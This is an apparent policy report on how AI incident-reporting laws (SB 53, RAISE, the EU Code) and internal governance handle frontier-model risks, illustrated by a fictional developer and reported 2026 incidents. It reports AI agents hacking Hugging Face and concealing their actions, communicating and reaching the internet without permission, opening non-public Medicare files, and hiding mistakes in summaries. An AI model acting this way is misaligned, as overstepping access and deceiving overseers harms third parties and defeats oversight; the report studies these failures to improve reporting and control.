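| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly information from 2027 |
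| RAISE | Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The same New York office; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised yearly information from 2028 |
| RAISE | Ownership statement | Large frontier developers | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | The same New York office | A list of the companies that filed |
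| EU Code | Model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | By market placement, then updates | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| EU Code | Serious incident | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Code doesn't require it |

### Whether the AI Act reaches models used only internally

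California's and New York's laws plainly cover internal use. In Europe, the AI Act's coverage of internal use is disputed because its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

On a narrow reading of the Act, its duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a model the company has never sold, because that model is still in this early period. On a broader reading, the exception depends on how the model is used. It wouldn't cover a model the company uses for ordinary work, such as protecting its network or handling its accounts, even if no customer can buy it.

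Parts of the Code support the broader reading. Signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with the "use" of a model as well as its sale, and to tracking serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains.

The broader reading seems right for a model doing ordinary business work. It helps less with the internal use that worries researchers most, which is models building their successors. That work is literally research and development, so the exception fits it well.

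Even under the broader reading, a model that never goes on the market would have no due date for its model report, because the report is due when a model goes on the market. The Code works better for internal versions of a model that the company also sells, because the report must describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ.

### Serious incidents that may not count

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California took the position that OpenAI's July incident at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

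That position is understandable given the definitions. There was no known death or injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The only remaining category is deception, and a model that breaks out of a test environment hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. For that category to apply, the developer would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A court might disagree with the state, but a developer has several reasonable grounds under the law for not reporting.

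The Code would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that the breach involved both an internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Because Sol had been released, much of the argument about internal-only models does not apply. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, so if it counted as serious, an initial report to the AI Office was due by 26 July at the latest.

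Entry 41 in Larch's register raises a similar problem. In that scenario, an intruder steals a tester's login and uses Alder to attack a hospital. Suppose Alder is above the compute threshold and one patient is injured. The intruder has kept control of the model, has harmed far fewer than 50 people, and may not have gained access to Alder's weights. Larch rated the scenario "critical", but its lawyers could argue that none of the four categories applies.

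SB 53 defines a critical safety incident somewhat more broadly in its rules protecting staff who raise concerns than in its rules on developers' reports. Under the staff rules, unauthorised access to weights counts if it damages property, and the model doesn't have to exceed the compute threshold. The legislature could have used the broader wording for developers' reports too.

### When a developer "discovers" an incident

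SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, but it doesn't define "discover". An engineer may see an alert, a manager may confirm it a week later, and a lawyer may decide another week later that the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of Hazel, another fictional Larch model, which is on sale in America and Europe.

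| Date in 2027 | Event | Deadline it sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Thieves copy Hazel's weights | None yet |
| 3 April | Larch's security team finds the theft | EU Code: 8 April |
| 20 May | The thieves use their copy to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured | None yet, because Larch doesn't know |
| 2 June | Police tell Larch that the stolen copy was involved | New York: 5 June. California: 17 June, if this is discovery |
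| 10 June | Larch's lawyers conclude that the event is a critical safety incident | California: 25 June, if this is discovery |

The vague word could delay Larch's report to California by eight days. New York's "reasonable belief" wording removes most of that uncertainty. The requirement for an injury causes a much longer delay. The AI Office would learn of the theft ten weeks before California's earliest deadline. Neither state's incident rules would require Larch to tell officials anything during the seven weeks when a warning might have protected the hospital.

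The 24-hour rule doesn't solve this. It applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the theft of model weights doesn't count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. Except in cases of deception, the emergency deadline therefore starts only after some harm has occurred.

### Developers write much of the standard

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but lets the developer decide how strict to be. Kodama and Chen emphasise that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because it can be fined for continuing past a threshold where it committed to pause, but probably not if it said only that it "may consider" pausing.

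New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, which should make the vaguest frameworks harder to defend. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The EU Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers, or other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but each company chooses where to set them.

If Larch's framework names a safety committee and gives it power to block internal use, abolishing the committee would be a material change, and Larch would have 30 days to publish a justification. If the framework requires only "appropriate internal oversight", Larch could abolish the committee without telling anyone outside the company.

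### Most filings still cover one model at a time

Companies write both transparency reports and European model reports for individual models as they bring them to market. However, the Code allows a company to write one report for several models when their risks, or the measures against them, can't be understood separately. Such a report could cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of models that are dangerous only together, if both models are within the Code's scope and the company notices the connection.

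The internal-use summary covers more of the company, but only catastrophic risks from frontier models. It can leave out stolen training methods and a smaller model with unusual knowledge. Larch could comply fully with both states' laws and still leave officials unaware of several risks in its own register.

### Arguments for confidentiality and light duties

The California Legislature says in SB 53 that incident reports and internal-use assessments may contain information that would endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident if it became public. A thief who read an honest report on internal use would learn where the company's monitoring is weak. Companies may also be more candid with officials than with the public, rivals or plaintiffs' lawyers.

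These reasons support withholding the details of a report, but they are weaker grounds for withholding nearly everything. Other developers can't fix a shared fault if they don't know about it, and a yearly summary could reach them many months late. Anonymising is difficult when few companies file, because a reader could often guess which one an entry describes. If Cal OES removes enough detail to prevent this, little may remain. The agency could publish the number of filings, the broad type of each incident and the time between discovery and report without helping a thief much.

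The case for light duties rests mostly on uncertainty about which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and gives public bodies some means of checking the results. New York and Illinois have since drawn on the same model.

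This is a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their own safeguards. It doesn't justify the narrow definition of an incident, because a law intended to produce evidence should cover near misses, which are more common than disasters and do less harm. Ziosi and her co-authors partly accept this, since they want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

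The duties are light partly because of uncertainty, but also because legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. In August 2025, it had written to Newsom about the burden of having different rules in different states. Diario TI treats the new request as a change of emphasis because the earlier letter didn't mention the bill by name. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers be required to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's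 security and compromise its confidential information.

That would cover conduct very similar to the July incident. But the quoted proposal is about monitoring, and a developer that detected such conduct might still not have to report it unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident.

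## How warnings from staff and incidents reach decision-makers

A developer can report an incident to a government only after someone in the company has noticed it and understood what it is. A warning usually has to get through four steps:

1. A person or an automatic monitor notices something unusual.
2. Someone classifies it, perhaps as a software fault, a security breach or a sign of misalignment.
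3. Someone with the authority to stop the work hears about it.
4. The company tells the people affected, a government or the public.

An event can go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the activity, or if the monitor is faulty. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months. An event that fits none of the company's categories can end up with a team that understands only part of it. Contractors may keep quiet because they want the next contract, and employees because they fear for their jobs. A company that knows what happened may still wait to tell outsiders until it has finished investigating.

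### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitor flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal system failed, responders discovered that agents had compromised it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the faults they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

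These warnings came about six weeks, two weeks, and six days before the attack, so OpenAI had some evidence in time. The weak points were classification and escalation. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Either the May team's observation never reached them, or it came without an explanation of why it mattered. A security team is used to compromised servers and can rebuild one, but a researcher who studies misalignment would probably have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating, and whether they would do it again on the rebuilt server.

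OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. It is writing a protocol that sets out which behaviours staff must escalate and who can halt the work.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating a 19 July alert about activity inside its network. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

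OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though the company has improved its methods since the breach, with hindsight. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. Neither change would have helped much on 27 June, when the monitor worked and staff responded but decided to let the evaluation continue.

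### California's protections for staff

California's SB 53 protects some employees who take a warning to a higher authority because they think colleagues are ignoring it. The law defines a "covered employee" as one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include a safety researcher or a security responder, but perhaps not an engineer who notices something odd in a training run. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a dangerous activity may not violate any law.

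SB 53 bars frontier developers, large or small, from using a policy or contract to stop covered employees from reporting certain concerns, and from retaliating against them for doing so. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, the office that receives developers' incident reports.

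Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The standard for using it is lower, since employees only have to believe in good faith that their information shows such a danger or violation. The company must then do two things:

- give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response
- share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

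The quarterly requirement is the only provision in SB 53 that obliges a developer to tell its directors anything, but it allows long delays. If a covered employee at OpenAI had used such a channel on 27 May, just after the company had briefed its directors for the second quarter, the next briefing could lawfully have taken place as late as 30 September, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that wants its directors to hear about an urgent report in time will have to set a shorter deadline.

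An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from speaking up. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

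These protections are less useful to someone who isn't sure that a problem is serious. OpenAI's May team saw unauthorised messages and internet access, but at that point it would have been hard to argue that the agents posed a specific danger of catastrophe. Companies therefore also need a way for staff to report behaviour that is merely strange.

Some staff make their warnings public by resigning. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September, claiming that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, his exit prompted several former AI employees to discuss their own resignations. Resigning draws attention, but it also removes someone who might have noticed later problems at the company.

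### OpenAI's channel for strange model behaviour

OpenAI created a channel for less clear-cut cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a possible incident, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

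| | Internal channel required by SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What they can report | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Model behaviour that conflicts with its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints |
| Who hears about it | The company, with a quarterly briefing for officers and directors | Senior safety and alignment leaders |
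| What follows | An update to the person who reported, every month | A decision on whether to investigate and whether to tell the public |
| Basis | State law | Voluntary company policy |

OpenAI's framework would have covered what the May team saw, but it deals only with models. An employee worried about a careless contractor or a weakened safety committee would need another channel. OpenAI can also change the framework at any time.

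Anthropic employees with ordinary clearance can read the full risk reports, so an employee who knows about an incident can check whether the company left it out.

Under its framework, OpenAI also aims to publish cases within six business days if they need little further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. It has set no fixed time for complex cases. The Hugging Face incident would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). For cases that affect a third party, OpenAI intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

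The incidents most likely to harm outsiders are therefore the ones without a deadline. OpenAI has a reason not to set one, because publishing details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. A private warning to the victim doesn't pose the same danger, so it could have a short, fixed deadline even when the public report doesn't.

### Contractors and their staff

A contractor that tests a model may be the first to see it misbehave. SB 53's protections don't help much because they cover a frontier developer's employees. If a tester at Quill, the contractor in Larch's risk register, saw the unreleased model Alder doing something dangerous, Larch wouldn't have to let the tester use its anonymous channel. The law's ban on retaliation wouldn't apply to Quill, because Quill isn't a frontier developer. Quill might also want to downplay the problem, particularly if it had set up the test badly.

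Larch's contract gives Quill 12 hours to report a suspected breach. A breach could still go unreported if a manager at Quill decided that what a tester saw wasn't one. Larch could reduce that risk by opening its own channel to Quill's testers, promising not to penalise prompt reports, and watching the live session logs itself. When Larch records an incident, it should include the date on which Quill first noticed it. Otherwise, if Quill held a warning for three weeks, the record would suggest that Larch had caught the incident on the first day.

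### How long companies took to discover and disclose incidents

For several incidents, the dates show how long the developer took to discover the event and how long it then took to tell anyone outside the company. Some of the dates for the Medicare incident come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out as a timeline. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed breaches dating back to April. Financial Express lists discovery dates for OpenAI's less serious cases. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless another year is given.

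| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | First disclosure to outsiders | Time to discover | Time from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face; 21 July, to the public | 9 days from the start | Less than a day; one day for the public |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the Australian government | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
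| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | After 21 July | 30 July | At least 82 days for the earliest | At most 9 days |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September | About seven months | 114 days |
| GPT-5.6 models hide mistakes in their summaries | During training | 9 July | 16 September | Unclear | 69 days |
| An unreleased OpenAI model adds unrelated instructions to its summaries | By 9 August | 9 August | 16 September | Unclear | 38 days |

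For the Hugging Face attack, "discovery" means the day OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, although it had received warnings much earlier. The row about the uploaded file combines accounts from Financial Express and the Indian Express, which appear to describe the same case.

Almost all of Anthropic's delay was in discovering its breaches. It found them only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that also followed the attack. One public disclosure seems to have led two companies to discover events they had missed for weeks or months. This is a good argument for disclosing incidents early, because other developers may have the same problem without knowing it.

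Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. According to The Indian Express, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

OpenAI took much longer to disclose its less serious cases after discovering them. The company explained that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often saved up several cases for one report or added them to the system card for a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes this explanation and a warning that the cases don't indicate how often models misbehave. The table is also probably missing the longest delays, because it can include only incidents that a company both found and disclosed.

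A company that discovers incidents late needs better monitoring and more searches of its old records. If the delay is in reporting instead, the company needs deadlines and someone with the authority to contact the victim before the investigation ends.

### The Medicare incident

OpenAI was slow both to discover an incident in Australia and to report it. In June, one of its agents opened non-public files on a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system, Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware counts 84 days between the access and the email, although it is 83 if both dates are in Australian time. Roughly two-thirds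 of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and the rest passed before it notified the agency.

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which also attracted hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September, the agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline, but it rated the impact as "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, because the warning had to go through the same steps of noticing, classifying and escalating inside the government.

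Officials also had reasons to avoid publicity. On 18 September, an employee in the responsible minister's office read about OpenAI's new disclosure targets and asked whether the company would report the Medicare incident publicly. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the case for keeping quiet to protect a flaw from attack. A developer shouldn't assume that the public will be informed because a victim has been told.

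OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said that it would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The review may well uncover more old incidents, which would make OpenAI's record look worse even as its reporting improved.

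### Which incidents met a legal definition

None of these incidents clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The state took the position that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet it. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that the attack "seemingly" wouldn't qualify under New York's or Illinois' laws either.

The category for deception comes closest. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's agent tried to hide its actions during the attack. California excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. For the category to apply, though, the agent must have deceived OpenAI itself, not just Hugging Face. The GPT-5.6 models that hid mistakes in their summaries raise a similar question, because they hid the mistakes from users. A misleading summary is also far less serious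 than a catastrophe.

The Medicare incident is further from the definition, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The European Code would have required a company that discovered a serious cybersecurity breach on 12 August to report it by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the model was unreleased, so it is disputed whether the Code would apply. Anthropic's breaches would be just as hard to fit into California's categories.

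Companies can also be slow to apply their own categories. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the company hadn't answered questions about whether the models met the "Critical" standard in its own safety framework. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they did. OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review. A company can reasonably take more than four days to reach a final classification, but it should treat the models as "Critical" in the meantime if there is a serious case that they are.

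### What a release review could have caught

A release review had a fair chance of catching the hidden mistakes in the GPT-5.6 summaries, since they occurred while OpenAI was training models for release. But there was little time, because OpenAI discovered the problem on 9 July, the date on the models' system card.

The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare incident mainly involved internal models that weren't due for a release review. Reviewing internal models before staff use them would help, but such reviews also miss problems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its "existing deployment evaluations had not captured" unwanted behaviour by another unreleased model (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*). The company saw the behaviour only because it was monitoring a limited internal trial.

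At Anthropic and Meta, the breaches happened during pre-release testing. A reviewer who reads the test results to judge a model's abilities has little reason to check whether the test reached a stranger's computer. Someone has to monitor the testing itself, as Larch does in entry 41 of its register.

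## Risk officers, risk committees and internal audit

The people who run a project are often the first to hear that something is wrong with it, and they usually want it to continue. Companies in older industries deal with this by giving some risk management to people outside the project. Most large ones use the three lines model, in which the teams that take risks manage them, risk staff advise and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board.

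*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates the three-lines model to the late 1990s or early 2000s, although its origins are obscure. The model became popular after the financial crisis, when bank regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. The true share is probably lower, because the figure excludes people who hadn't heard of the model. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, though the big companies seemed to have internal auditors.

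### How the model handles one decision

Suppose that in July 2027 Larch, the fictional developer, considers giving all 300 of its engineers access to its unreleased model, Alder, to find faults in the company's code. Alder is good at hacking and doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Until now, only the cyber research team and eight outside testers have used it.

**The research team** makes the proposal and owns the risk. Dana Whitlock, the head of cyber research, describes the benefits, writes new scenarios for the risk register and sets the controls. In one scenario, an intruder steals an engineer's login and gets both Alder and the code it is examining. Schuett would give the lowest level of responsibility to the researcher leading the project and the highest to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. These people know the model best, but they also have a deadline to meet.

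**The risk officer**, Marta Lind, helps Whitlock improve the proposal and looks for weaknesses in it. Larch's security team has caught at least 19 of every 20 simulated stolen logins, but only in drills with eight testers. With 300 engineers, the team would have to watch nearly 40 times as many people. Lind objects and suggests starting with 30 engineers for a month. She can raise this objection only if she has the full drill results. Schuett cites research finding that risk staff at banks may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them.

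Larch has to decide in advance what happens if the head of research disagrees with Lind. If she can only advise, he can go ahead anyway. A veto would prevent that, but researchers might worry less about risks that someone else has to approve. Lind would also have a reason to refuse too often, since she would be blamed for accidents and get no credit for discoveries. Larch could instead let her objection delay the plan for ten working days. The chief executive could lift the hold only by sending written reasons to the board.

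Internal audit takes no part in the decision, so that the auditors don't later have to check their own judgement. In October, they ask whether Lind received all the drill results, whether anyone used Alder before the approval, and what staff did when a warning indicator crossed its threshold. They report their findings to the board.

The auditors can be useful without examining everything. Suppose that 12 of the 300 engineers' accounts have permissions that nobody approved. If the auditors pick 30 accounts at random and read the logs for each, they have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If they pick 60, the chance is more than 93 per cent. Finding one would be reason enough to check the rest.

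### The European Code's version

Similarly, companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree under Commitment 8 to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and assign each part to someone.

| Responsibility | Who normally has it | Place in the three lines model | At Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board, above all three lines | Directors who receive Lind's objection |
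| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | First line | The head of research and Whitlock |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Second line | Lind |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar person, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside reviewers where appropriate | Third line | The auditors who return in October |

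Companies can depart from the normal arrangement, but regulators will presume that those that follow it have met this part of the Code. Smaller companies have simpler options. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that the Code lets companies choose how to organise assurance and who provides it.

The rule on support and monitoring matters most for independence because it stops a company from making its head of research the main check on research. The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget, but if Lind wants to repeat one of Whitlock's tests, she will need time on machines that the research department probably controls.

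The Code covers only systemic risk from models, so Larch would have to decide whether Lind and the auditors also examine risks such as stolen research secrets or careless contractors.

### Who can stop a project at three developers

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the power to stop a project belongs mostly to senior managers or to committees of them.

OpenAI divides its work on a model into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people outside the company get access to it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company assesses whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

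OpenAI changes its protections because a model's access changes. It can't yet rely on a new model to behave well, so it now trains frontier models with no live internet connection. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, company messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own alignment and on real-time monitoring.

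Larch's decision about Alder would probably need a review under this system, because the model would be moving from research into ordinary internal work. But a model's users can increase from 30 to 3,000 while it stays in the internal stage. OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before broader internal deployment. A company could apply the same rule to any large increase in users or permissions.

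The Safety Advisory Group is the main group that challenges such decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders who recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so the group can object to a project but can't stop it by itself. Its independence depends on how many of its members also run research or products. The November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is not entirely clear which ones its members see.

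OpenAI does stop work in practice. On 7 August it paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, after a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration fault, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. All three stops came after the Hugging Face attack, when outsiders were watching closely, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI's managers will do under pressure than of whether a risk officer could force them to stop.

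OpenAI has also built what it calls a control room. Someone has to decide to use it, and it can then stop further model output in a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

Anthropic gives more power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy in force in mid-2025 made the officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts and telling the board about serious breaches of the policy. Under the 2026 version, the officer and the chief executive share the decisions on risk reports. If both have to agree, the officer can block a decision the chief executive wants.

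In October 2024, Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. A scientist that senior will understand the models and is hard for colleagues to ignore. But he also helps to lead the research whose risks he is judging. Under the Code's normal arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring can't do both. Anthropic could meet that condition by giving the Code's role to someone else.

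The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might review and approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Several councils can bring in more kinds of expertise than one officer has. They also make it harder to tell who is responsible, particularly because the framework offered the three as examples and didn't assign each decision to one of them.

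### What twelve companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in a December 2025 study and gave quotations and reasons for every score. The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent.

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none had committed to a central risk function, a department that brings together risk work from across the company.

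A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent for governance, 55 percentage points above the median. That gap is wider than in any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. This makes weak governance harder to excuse than weak risk estimates.

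The study scored published documents, so a company could score zero on internal audit and still employ internal auditors. Alphabet and Microsoft both employed them in 2022, though those auditors may spend little time on AI catastrophes. Companies also earned points for making a commitment, whether or not it was a good one, and the researchers had to use their own judgement.

Some of this has changed since the study. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company regards full safety cases as a goal, and its guidelines are early. Two months later, OpenAI described its staged reviews. Anthropic now sends criticism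 from internal reviewers to its board along with its risk reports.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. The article also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

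OpenAI may also have lost some internal scrutiny. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company had broken up its Preparedness team and moved the work into other groups. The team tested whether OpenAI's models could help with biological or cyber attacks. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog. If the account is right, the effect depends on who the testers now report to. Testers inside a research group may learn about a dangerous model sooner, but they may also answer to the person who wants to use it.

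Most of these changes add reviews by management or by outsiders. None of them creates an internal audit function.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses "internal audit" for a team that evaluates a company's risk management, is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. Colleagues who criticise a draft risk report do useful work, but they aren't internal auditors in this sense if the managers whose work they review decide their pay and promotions.

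Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit. Auditors could find risk practices that don't work. Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months, and an auditor who regularly sent test requests through them might have found it sooner. Auditors could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company manages them. Directors otherwise depend on managers to report on their own performance. Finally, employees could take concerns to the auditors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel but doesn't require independent people to run it. Employees might trust the channel more if the people reading their reports didn't work for the managers they were complaining about.

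He also sets out three limits. One is friction, since engineers have to answer auditors' questions and produce records when they could be building something. That lost time matters at a company racing its competitors, though a developer that has just halted training for 11 days might consider a few days of interviews a small burden.

Senior managers can also capture the auditors. If the chief executive controls the audit budget, auditors may drop findings without being told to, because they can work out which ones would put next year's budget at risk. The board can reduce this danger by appointing the head of audit, setting the budget and meeting the auditors without managers present. These measures work less well if the directors are close to the chief executive.

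The benefits also depend on the ability of individual auditors. An auditor trained to check invoices may not notice that a test of Alder's hacking skills was too easy. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and a developer would usually pay them more to build models than to audit.

There is some evidence that internal audit works in other companies. Schuett (2022) cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. However, the sample is small, and perceived risk can fall without any change in actual risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but auditors are much more familiar with fraud than with AI models whose outputs conceal mistakes.

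### What the auditors would check, and how often

Gomez and colleagues work out how a frontier developer could set up internal audit. They distinguish three levels of audit and compare them by cost, how much they slow down releases, and how quickly their findings go out of date.

| Level | What auditors might check at Larch | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
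| Model | Whether the tests of Alder measure its real hacking ability | Quickly | High | High |
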